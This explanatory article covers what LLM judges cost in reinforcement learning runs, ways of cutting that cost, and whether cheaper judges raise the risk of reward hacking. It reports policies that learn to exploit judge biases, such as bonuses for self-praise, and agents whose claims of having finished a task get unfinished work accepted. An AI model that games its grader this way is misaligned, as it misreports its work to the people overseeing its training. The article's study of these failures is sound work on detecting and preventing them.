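# Paying for judges in large-scale reinforcement learning: what grading costs, how it is cut, and whether the cuts invite reward hacking

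## How rollouts are graded and why the grader can be exploited

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With language models, this is simplest when a program can do the grading, for example by comparing an answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Programs can't grade much of what people want from these models, such as faithful summaries of contracts or sound medical advice, so developers have a second language model grade those attempts. Each call to the second model costs money, and a single training run can make anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of calls. The second model also makes mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

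The *policy* is the model in training. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at a task, which may be a two-line answer or a long session as an agent. A *judge* is a model that grades rollouts, and a *verifier* is a program that grades them, such as a test suite.

### One training step

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, came from the DeepSeekMath paper. The policy first produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and the grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm then converts rewards into *advantages* by comparing each rollout with its own group:

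$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. The algorithm then updates the policy's weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages in either direction have a stronger effect. To keep the policy from changing too sharply, the algorithm caps how much credit one update can get from changing a rollout's probability, and penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

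If a judge grades four summaries of one contract 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the first summary, discourages the fourth and leaves the other two alone. But if the fourth summary ends with a sentence saying that it is accurate, and the judge adds 0.5 to any summary with such a sentence, its grade becomes 0.9 and the four advantages become 0.58, −0.96, −0.96 and 1.35. Training now reinforces the worst summary most. The best summary has less than half its former advantage, and training discourages the two middling summaries, which the judge graded correctly.

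A mistake of this sort does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose the grade is pass or fail and the group has sixteen rollouts. If eight pass, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.9, whether it is a real solution or a wrong answer that the grader passed by mistake. The larger advantage is useful when the lone pass is a real solution to a difficult problem, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a reason for caution about variants of GRPO that drop the division by the standard deviation.

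A single training run can require millions of grades. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with sixteen rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each of which needed a grade. DeepSeek graded them with programs.

### Graders from cheap to expensive

Those programs were simple. For maths, the policy had to put its final answer in a set place, often a box, where a rule could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the submitted code against prepared test cases. Verifiers like these usually cost little compared with generating the rollout, although a long test suite for a large code base can be slow. Their results are also sometimes wrong, since an incorrect program can pass every test.

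A scalar reward model costs more. It is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of responses, labeled to show which one a person or another model preferred. It grades a rollout in one pass through the network, without generating text.

A judge that reasons before it grades reads the task, the rollout and often a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. It then writes an assessment followed by a verdict. Its cost grows with the length of everything it reads and writes. The most expensive judges also use tools, which let them open the files an agent left behind, run the code again or look up a cited source. For long agent sessions, this may be the only way to find out whether the policy's final message is accurate, but each tool call adds text for the judge to process.

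A judge's accuracy doesn't reliably rise with its price. According to Lambert, judges that write out their verdicts tend to score below the cheaper scalar models on benchmarks built for reward models.

### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

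$$\text{judge score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise can make the same judge give the same rollout 0.6 one time and 0.7 the next. Bias is the error that would remain however many repeated scores were averaged, because it comes from features of the rollout such as length, flattery, a confident tone, or a claim to have met every requirement.

Averaging repeated grades reduces noise, but it removes a bias only when the developer varies whatever triggers it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent from one grade to the next, the average of four grades has noise of 0.1 and the average of sixteen has 0.05. A bonus of 0.5 for self-praise is still 0.5 after sixteen grades, at sixteen times the price. When DeepSeek compared pairs of responses to build training data for a reward model, it queried its judge four times per pair, shuffled which response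 came first and averaged the results. The shuffling turned a preference for one position into noise, which the averaging reduced. Length can't be shuffled this way, so DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset at comparable lengths.

When noise raises a rollout's grade, training reinforces whatever that rollout contained, but the next grade that noise lowers undoes the effect. A bias rewards the same feature in every group where only some rollouts have it, so its effects add up over thousands of steps. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected rise in quality is a fixed share of the rise in score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, quality is expected to rise half as much as the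 score. Such an error cannot make quality fall while the score rises. In their experiments quality did fall, so either the error followed some other distribution or something besides independent noise was involved. They expected the main cause to be that training had moved the policy's responses away from the kind that the reward model had learned from.

Wang and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a larger open model as the judge, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected one of four chosen features: particular words, phrases of blessing, a certain format or explicit self-praise. They tested each feature on two datasets, one of instruction following and one of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the judge's ordinary grade flattened or fell. The ordinary grade has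 unknown biases, so it is only a proxy for true quality, but scores on HealthBench, which also supplied the health questions for training, also suggest that the bonus can reduce quality. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training was reinforcing the feature along with the quality. The remaining two runs, which rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following and the special format in health answers, showed no exploitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

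An *accepted error* is a rollout that fails the task but is accepted by the training judge (the judge whose grade is the reward) or a cheap verifier. *Reward hacking* is training that raises the reward by producing more accepted errors instead of better work. Wang and colleagues' formal condition for reward hacking is that the average bias term rises while average true quality does not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter condition for the related term *overoptimization*, which is that a higher reward must strictly lower true quality. A run in which both the quality of the work and the number of accepted errors increase meets neither condition, even though some of its reward comes from accepted errors.

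The *exploitable gap* is the set of errors that the judge accepts and the policy can learn to produce. It is smaller than the set of all the judge's mistakes. In the two uneventful runs, for example, the reward was flawed, but the policy did not learn to exploit the flaw in several hundred steps of training.

### The cost problem before language-model judges

Before anyone trained chatbots this way, Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the problem of objectives that are impractical to evaluate often in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy a user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every episode, so training relies on a rougher signal, such as whether any dirt is visible. They proposed experiments in which agents see their true reward in only a small fraction of episodes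 and must also learn from the rest. They distinguished this problem, in which the designer has the right objective but can't evaluate it often, from reward hacking, in which the designer has written down the wrong one. Yet they expected limited oversight to make reward hacking worse, because thorough oversight might catch tricks that a rougher signal misses.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a predictor to supply the reward, because using people's feedback directly was "prohibitively expensive". The predictor learned from contractors' comparisons of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about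 25 dollars for computing.

The saving depended on collecting new labels throughout training. When the predictor was trained only on comparisons from the beginning of a run, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. This happened because the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and training maximized that part.

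OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied the method to a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports policies of up to 175 billion parameters and a reward model of only 6 billion. The smaller size saved a lot of compute, and training a reward model at 175 billion could be unstable. The paper gives little evidence that this choice sacrificed accuracy. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. For labelers whose choices had not gone into training, the figure was 69.6%. OpenAI still penalized the policy for drifting from the starting model, to limit overoptimization of the reward model. Average agreement is weak evidence of how a reward model will hold up during training, because training favors outputs that the reward model wrongly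 scores highly.

Gao and colleagues then measured that search. They let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, called its score the gold reward, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Policies trained against the small models first gained gold reward and later lost it. The curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

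where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far training has moved it. The coefficient $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A larger reward model therefore lets training go further before quality turns down, but on this formula it turns down eventually for any $\beta$ above zero.

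By 2025 DeepSeek had decided not to use learned graders for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such graders were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them took substantial compute and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, which rules could not grade, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. Limiting reward models this way is harder when the whole run is meant to train open-ended work, as in the rubric-based training for health care, creative writing and scientific assistance that has spread since.

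This history doesn't show whether saving on the judge creates the errors that training exploits or only changes how large they are. Gao and colleagues' design could not test this because it defined the larger model's score as the truth, so every error belonged to the smaller model. A real expensive judge also has biases, and a cheap judge shares some of them. If training mostly exploits biases peculiar to the cheap judge, a larger grading budget would remove most of the problem. But if it mostly exploits the shared biases, the expensive judge would have accepted the same bad rollouts at a higher price.

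## Working out the grading bill for a run

How much higher that price would be comes down to a multiplication. The number of judge calls in a run is

$$\text{calls} = U \times T \times G \times k$$

where $U$ is the number of updates to the policy, $T$ the number of tasks per update, $G$ the number of rollouts per task and $k$ the number of judge calls per rollout. If one judge grades each rollout once, $k$ is 1. If the developer makes a separate call for every criterion in a rubric, $k$ is the number of criteria times the number of repeats times the number of judges on the panel. Ten criteria, graded twice by each of three judges, take 60 calls per rollout.

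Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and they charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens that it reads. The bill is therefore

$$\text{cost} = \text{calls} \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of tokens that a call reads and writes, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Most judges read far more than they write, because they need the task, the rubric and the whole rollout to produce a verdict of a few hundred tokens. Long reasoning before the verdict can reverse this. A panel of different models needs one such calculation per model.

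### From fifty thousand calls to a million

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, worked through an example for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their benchmark tests models as judges of 1,019 recorded sessions, some as long as 100 steps. For each session, the judge reads the last five screenshots and the text of every thought and action. For the training run they assumed 200 updates, 16 tasks per update, 16 rollouts per task and one call per rollout:

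$$200 \times 16 \times 16 \times 1 = 51{,}200 \text{ calls}$$

At the benchmark's average cost per session, they estimate the bill at about 4,000 dollars with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge they tested. It would be 2,300 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68 dollars with a 9-billion-parameter judge they trained for the purpose. The last figure is what a provider would charge to run a model of that size. A laboratory that runs the model itself pays for GPU time instead.

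The table uses the lower of two figures for Opus. Sun and colleagues give the cost of judging all 1,019 sessions with it as 86.04 dollars in one place and about 100 dollars in another, which imply about 4,300 and 5,000 dollars for the run. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by judging a few hundred of their own rollouts and dividing the invoice by the number of rollouts.

| Judge | 1,019 sessions (dollars) | One session (cents) | 51,200 calls (dollars) | One million calls (dollars) |
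|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.04 | 8.4 | 4,320 | 84,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.44 | 4.5 | 2,280 | 44,600 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.37 | 2.0 | 1,020 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.20 | 0.61 | 310 | 6,100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 | 0.20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Trained 9B judge | 1.36 | 0.13 | 68 | 1,300 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million rollouts, so a million is not an extreme case. At 8.4 cents each, paying a judge to grade them would have cost about 450,000 dollars. This is only a rough guide to what DeepSeek saved by grading with programs, because the 8.4 cents is for judging computer sessions, and maths answers would cost a different amount. Developers also rarely get a run right the first time, and every trial run has its own grading bill.

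### Calls per rollout

The factor $k$ is easy to underestimate because several common ways of making grades more reliable raise it, the simplest being to repeat each grade. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same session with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of the verdicts changed, so repeats have some noise to remove. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost, because good judges tend to make mistakes on the same sessions. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting, which makes each call more expensive, increased its accuracy only from 89.0% to 90.4%.

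Comparing rollouts with one another can multiply the calls further. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that judges that write out their verdicts are better at choosing between two responses than at scoring one, and they build the reward from such choices. For a group of $m$ rollouts, comparing every pair takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, which is 120 for a group of sixteen. A sorting procedure needs roughly $m \log_2 m$, or 64. Their cheaper variant compares each rollout only with $n$ fixed reference responses, called anchors, and takes $m \times n$ calls, which is 32 with two anchors but 64, the same as sorting, with four. They also propose asking the judge several times about each pair and taking the majority answer. Five votes per pair would raise the totals to 600 for all pairs, 320 for sorting and 160 for two anchors, while scoring each rollout once takes 16 calls. The judge also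 has to read two responses per comparison instead of one.

Comparisons cost more because judges tend to favor whichever response comes first, and the usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) halved that cost by running each comparison once, always with the policy's response second. This makes it harder for the policy to win, but it affects every rollout the same way, so none has an obvious advantage over another.

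A judge for long agent sessions may make dozens of calls to reach one verdict, but its cost also depends on the number of tokens in each call and the price per token. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that first converts the session into a written timeline. For every step, one call describes what changed on the screen and another identifies the button or field the agent used, so a session of twenty steps needs 40 calls for the timeline alone. A further call then reads the timeline and returns either a verdict or questions about individual screenshots, for up to eight rounds. This was still the cheapest of the four judges compared in the paper, because each call is short and goes to a 9-billion-parameter model that costs 4 cents per million tokens read and 20 cents per million written.

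### What training runs paid

Judge fees can be modest. Lei and colleagues trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long articles, using Alibaba's Qwen-Plus to compare each article with a reference. They report that each run took 24 hours on eight GPUs and 53.50 dollars in judge fees. A run had about 400 updates with 32 articles each, or about 12,800 comparisons, so each comparison cost about 0.42 cents. If a GPU rents for 2 dollars an hour, the GPUs would cost 384 dollars per run, and grading would be about an eighth of the total.

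Judging would have taken a larger share of the bill with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agreed with people more often than Qwen-Plus did (0.82 against 0.75) but cost 7.5 times as much per token read and 12.5 times as much per token written. The same number of tokens would have cost between 400 and 670 dollars, more than the GPUs. Generating the reference articles before training cost 609 dollars in fees, as much as judging eleven runs with Qwen-Plus. A budget for grading by comparison needs to include the references, although later runs can reuse them.

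Costs rise fastest when the judge has to look things up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false statements, and checking a correction properly requires a web search. They estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the reward would have cost about $344,000 over 300 updates, or $1,150 per update. They spent about $3,800 on rewards instead. Most of the saving came from using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Gemma itself judged whether each correction was legible and on topic.

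That is a 90-fold difference, but the two figures are not fully comparable. The larger is an estimate for a run that nobody carried out. The smaller covers the cost of computing rewards during training, but not the cost of the labels used to train the probes, which Gemini produced with web search. The developer pays for those labels once instead of at every update.

### Time and hardware

Running a judge on the developer's own hardware adds no separate bill, but it still takes up GPUs and can keep other GPUs waiting. The clearest measurement comes from Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a model to answer questions by searching a document collection over several rounds. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, and the judge only decided which rounds of a successful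 search deserved credit.

Adding the judge raised the training time from 8.8 to 11.7 hours, or by 33%, which the paper calls moderate. But the judge also ran on its own GPU. The run used four GPUs for 8.8 hours without the judge, or 35.2 GPU-hours, and five GPUs for 11.7 hours with it, or 58.5 GPU-hours. GPU-hours therefore rose by 66%, twice the percentage increase in training time.

The judge's own GPU accounted for only half of the extra 23.3 GPU-hours. The other half came from the four training GPUs, which the run occupied for 2.9 hours longer. They probably spent much of that time waiting for verdicts, although the policy may also have learned to produce longer rollouts. A calculation based on judge tokens alone would have left out the training GPUs' half.

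The judge in this run was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single large GPU. If a bigger judge had needed eight GPUs for the same 11.7 hours, the run would have taken about 140 GPU-hours, four times as many as without a judge.

### What else the money could buy

Those GPU-hours could also have gone into more training. After 200 updates, the search model scored 31.4 on a set of difficult questions with the judge and 29.9 with ordinary GRPO. In the 58.5 GPU-hours that the run with the judge used, the ordinary run could have run for about 330 updates, and the paper doesn't report what score it would have reached. The experiment shows that the judge improved training per update, but not whether it was the best use of the GPUs.

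If producing a rollout and training on it costs $c_r$ and grading it costs $c_j$, a budget $B$ pays for $B/(c_r + c_j)$ rollouts. Wan and colleagues trained their computer-use agents for 75 updates with 64 rollouts each, which took roughly a day on eight GPUs. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, that is about 384 dollars for 4,800 rollouts, or about 8 cents each. If these sessions cost as much to judge as those in OSReward, Opus would add 8.4 cents to each rollout, more than doubling the cost of the run, while the 9-billion-parameter judge would add 0.13 cents. The same budget would then pay for about twice as many rollouts with the small judge as with Opus, though the extra rollouts are useful only if the small judge's grades are good enough to learn from.

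The same costs help to decide between grading one rollout several times and grading more rollouts once. Let $\sigma_n^2$ be the variance of the judge's noise and $\sigma_q^2$ the variance in true quality among rollouts for the same task. If the noise is independent from one grade to the next, sampling theory gives the number of grades per rollout that yields the most precise average for the money:

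$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_q^2} \cdot \frac{c_r}{c_j}}$$

If a rollout costs 8 cents and the noise variance is one quarter of the variance in quality, $r^*$ is about 4 for the small judge and about 0.5 for Opus. With Opus, the money for a second grade would therefore be better spent on another rollout. This is a rough guide, since GRPO uses differences within a group rather than a plain average. It also applies only to noise, because repeated grades don't remove bias.

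### Savings that leave the verdict unchanged

Some savings carry no risk of making the judge accept more errors, because it gets the same input and gives the same verdict. Developers should make all of these savings before they consider a weaker judge.

Rollouts in a batch finish at different times, so a judge can start grading the first ones while others are still running. Wan and colleagues start grading before a rollout ends. After an agent clicks or types, the policy's GPUs sit idle while the computer it is operating responds. Their system uses these gaps to write the timeline entries for earlier steps, so only the final questions and the verdict remain when the session ends.

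They trained the same policy with and without this overlap. Without it, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. With it, the overhead fell to 7.9 seconds and the round to 48.8. The policy and its environment took about the same time in both cases (40.2 and 40.9 seconds). The overhead fell by 66% in browser tasks but only 39% in operating-system tasks. A judge that needs the whole session in a single call can't use this method within a session, because it can't start until the session ends.

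Running judge calls in parallel also saves time, though the token bill stays the same. The verdict on one rollout usually doesn't depend on the verdict on another, so a batch can go to the judge all at once. Lei and colleagues measured a delay of 1.16 seconds before Qwen-Plus produced its first token. Over 12,800 calls made one after another, this delay alone would add up to about four hours. In parallel batches of 32, it occurs 400 times and adds up to about eight minutes. A developer running the judge on its own hardware needs enough capacity to handle a whole batch at once.

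Caching reduces the token bill. While a language model reads a text, the server can store the intermediate results. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them and processes only what is new. This helps with judges because they often read one rollout many times. Wan and colleagues found in their server logs that each new call in a case reused everything from the call before it. Their cost estimates therefore treat repeated text as free and charge for new input and all output. This makes the estimates slightly too low, since stored results take up memory and the model still has to use them as it writes.

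Suppose a rubric has twelve criteria of 50 tokens each, the rollout is 10,000 tokens long, and the judge writes 200 tokens per criterion. At Qwen-Plus's prices in *Writing-RL* ($0.40 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written), twelve separate calls cost 5.1 cents per rollout without caching. With caching, they cost 0.7 cents if repeated text is free, or 1.2 cents if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for it. Over a million rollouts, the three totals are about $51,000, $7,000 and $12,000. To get these savings, the prompt has to put the rollout first and the criterion last, because the server can reuse text only up to the first difference between prompts.

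A developer can also skip judge calls that cannot affect the update. If a rollout in the wrong format gets a reward of zero whatever its content, a program can check the format before calling the judge. In the search-agent experiment, the method of Wang, Xi and colleagues multiplies each rollout's advantage by a weight for each search round, using the judge's verdicts to set the weights. It gives all the rounds of a failed search the same weight, so those rounds need no verdict. Rounds also need no verdict when every rollout in their group succeeds, because all the advantages are then zero and the weights have no effect.

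Unlike the previous savings, showing the judge less of the rollout produces a different judge, and a developer should test it as one. When Sun and colleagues replaced the last five screenshots with the last three, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. But image changes of this sort altered 5–7% of individual verdicts, with mistakes in one direction offsetting those in the other. The change is no larger than the judge's own noise, so it may well be acceptable. Leaving out the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts.

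### Grading several criteria in one call

In the example with twelve criteria, grading the whole rubric in a single call would cost 0.7 cents, a seventh of the price of separate calls without caching, but it may make the grades less accurate. The judge has to find evidence for each criterion among material that bears on the others. It also sees its earlier verdicts as it writes each new one, so a favorable early verdict could raise the later grades.

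The closest measurement concerns screenshots rather than criteria. Wan and colleagues selected 123 computer sessions in which a single screenshot showed whether the agent had succeeded. When they added other screenshots from the same session to that one, the F1 score of the judge, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 68 to 61. F1 combines the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct with the share of real successes that it accepts. Meaningless images of the same length did not cause a similar drop, so the competing content was responsible rather than the length of the input.

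Whether a judge errs by accepting failures or by rejecting successes matters for training. With more screenshots, the judge accepted slightly more of the real successes, but the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. If criteria compete for a judge's attention in the same way, a combined call would produce more false acceptances. The risk is probably greatest when the criteria depend on different parts of a long rollout, and when the judge is small. A rubric with two or three criteria about one short paragraph is much less of a concern.

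A developer can test this cheaply by grading a few hundred rollouts both ways and having a reference judge, a stronger model used only to measure quality, decide the cases where the results differ. The extra accepted errors matter more than the overall rate of disagreement. With caching, separate calls in the example cost only 0.7 to 1.2 cents, so the saving may be too small to justify any loss of accuracy.

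### Whether falling prices end the pressure

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If judging follows that trend, the 51,200 calls that cost 4,300 dollars with Opus would cost about 330 dollars after one year and 26 dollars after two, for the same accuracy. The grading budget will soon limit developers very little if their tasks and policy stay the same.

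Tasks and policies usually change, however, and a fixed benchmark score is an imperfect guide to what a judge needs. Gemini 3 Flash judged the OSReward sessions for $2 with 87.0% accuracy overall, while Opus cost $86 and reached 89.7%. But on 284 hard sessions, chosen largely because human annotators had disagreed about them, Flash scored 57.0% and Opus 69.7%. Many of these sessions were failures that looked like completed tasks. As policies stop making obvious mistakes, such cases will probably make up more of the remaining failures. The developer will then need a judge that does well on hard cases, and cheap models may take much longer to reach that standard than to reach a good average.

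Rollouts are also getting longer. Wan and colleagues note that computer-use sessions have grown from tens of steps to hundreds. Longer sessions give the judge more to read and are harder to judge. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the average accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once sessions went past 16 steps. A developer may therefore pay for both more tokens and a better model.

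When models get cheaper, rollouts cost less to produce as well as to grade. If $c_r$ and $c_j$ both fall 13-fold, grading takes the same share of the budget as before, and switching to a small judge still pays for the same proportion of extra rollouts. The total may not fall if developers spend the savings on larger runs. If sessions become ten times as long and a run includes twice as many, the judge has about twenty times as much to read, and the grading bill would be about 50% higher even after a year in which prices fell 13-fold.

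## Replacing the expensive judge with a smaller one

Longer sessions and larger runs can keep the grading bill high even as prices fall, so developers look for judges that cost a small fraction as much as the best models. The simplest choice is a cheaper general-purpose model. A developer can also train a small model to imitate expensive judges, read a verdict from a small model's internal activations, or have a large model write grading programs that cost almost nothing to run. These judges usually make more mistakes than the best one available. Some mistakes harm training far more than others, but an average accuracy score counts them all equally.

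### Why average accuracy misleads

On OSReward, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 at 1/42 of the price, but it fell well behind on the 284 hard sessions. Flash accepted more of the real successes than Opus did (96.6% against 91.1%), which offset much of its lower accuracy on failures. It accepted 20.2% of all failed sessions, nearly twice Opus's 11.1%, and 55.6% of those in the hard set, against 30.3% for Opus. The table shows how Sun and colleagues scored these two judges and several others, including two that they trained themselves and named OS-Shepherd. All figures are percentages.

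| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Full set: failures rejected | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: failures rejected | Hard set: successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 79.8 | 57.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.2 | 87.2 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7 | 59.9 | 39.4 | 14.1 | 97.7 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 57.6 | 66.3 |
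| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.2 | 74.5 | 51.1 | 36.9 | 83.7 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 62.7 | 60.1 | 68.6 |

Accuracy on the hard set can also mislead, because about 70% of its sessions are failures. A judge that rejected everything would score about 70%, roughly the same as Opus. If successes and failures count equally, Flash scores 65.2% and Opus 69.7%, so Flash is only somewhat worse at telling successes from failures. The bigger difference is that Flash accepts far more of the doubtful sessions, which a developer may be able to correct. Sun and colleagues suggest a prompt that makes the judge check explicitly whether the task is complete, but they left testing it to later work.

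Accepted failures matter most when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in a share $s$ of its rollouts, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures. The share of accepted rollouts that are really failures is then

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + sa}$$

With the full-set rates and a policy that succeeds half the time, 11% of the rollouts accepted by Opus, the best judge, are wrong, compared with 17% for Flash. If the policy succeeds in one rollout out of ten, these shares rise to 52% and 65%.

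Most judges err toward acceptance. The 27 models in the study accepted three failures for every success they rejected, and the strongest judges accepted about two. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept a task that the agent had not finished. In one session, the task required the command `git status`, which never appeared in the terminal, but several judges accepted the session based on the agent's own account.

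This happens because judges rely more on the agent's text than on the screenshots, but most of the useful text is the record of actions. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. A judge that never sees the reasoning might be harder to mislead, and a developer could test this cheaply.

Cheaper judges aren't always more lenient. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reject about 87% of failures on the full set, close to Opus, but they also reject nearly a fifth of real successes on that set and about half on the hard set. A policy can't exploit these false rejections to raise its reward, but they discourage good rollouts during training. Some of the rejected rollouts reached the goal by an unexpected route, so a strict judge may also train the policy to avoid unusual solutions.

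Using a larger model also doesn't fix leniency. The open Qwen3-VL models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters each rejected fewer than one in ten of the hard failures.

### Distilling strong judges into a small one

Sun and colleagues made OS-Shepherd-9B by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to be stricter, without new human labels. Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 98.9% of successes on the full set but also 40% of failures.

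The researchers first gathered sessions in which agents built on five families of models worked on websites and on Windows and Ubuntu machines, then added public recordings that also covered Macs and phones. Strong judges graded the sessions, with the number of screenshots varying between gradings, and produced 321,631 verdicts. The training data kept only the roughly 70,000 sessions on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. Most judging mistakes are false acceptances, so the researchers had deliberately collected many sessions in which the agent failed.

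The small model then learned to imitate a strong judge's verdict and written reasoning. The reasoning usually came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing the styles of several judges had made early training unstable. If Gemini's verdict differed from the agreed one, the researchers used the reasoning of a judge that had reached the agreed verdict.

After this stage, the small judge's main remaining weakness was failed sessions that look like successes. The last stage trained the judge with a short run of reinforcement learning. It used about 3,100 sessions, most of them failures of this kind, on which the judge's default verdict was wrong but some of its randomly sampled verdicts were right. The sampled verdicts had to differ because GRPO, the training algorithm, gets no training signal from a group of identical verdicts. The judge graded each session eight times. A correct verdict in the right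 format received a reward of 1, a wrong verdict in the right format received 0.1, and anything else received 0.

The judge's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard set. On the hard set, it rejected 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted only 66.3% of successes, down from 97.7%. When failures and successes are weighted equally, the hard-set score rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. Most of the improvement on hard cases therefore came from the judge becoming stricter, and only a little from it getting better at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage likewise changed where the model erred much more than how often it erred.

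By the measure that counts both kinds equally, Gemini 3 Flash does better than OS-Shepherd-9B on the hard set (65.2% against 61.9%) and costs only about 50% more. The smaller judge accepts fewer hard failures, which is still valuable in a source of reward, and developers can run it on their own machines.

The strictness carried over to other tasks. Sun and colleagues also compared the judges with the hand-written verifiers of three older benchmarks not used in training. The OS-Shepherd models agreed with the verifiers more often than any other open judge on two of the benchmarks, and about as often as the leading commercial judges on the third.

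The 35-billion-parameter version, trained the same way, was hardly better. It scored slightly lower on the full set, and the 2.5-point difference in hard failures rejected is about five sessions out of 198. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter model. Both also learned from the same labels, which may limit them equally.

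Those labels were a large one-off expense. At GPT-5.5's average price per session on OSReward, 321,631 verdicts would cost about $14,000, about as much as using GPT-5.5 to judge six training runs of 51,200 calls each. Other developers of computer-use agents can avoid this expense because Sun and colleagues released the models and the data. Anyone who wants a distilled judge for another kind of task has to pay for labels and should include that cost in the grading budget.

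### What the agreement filter leaves out

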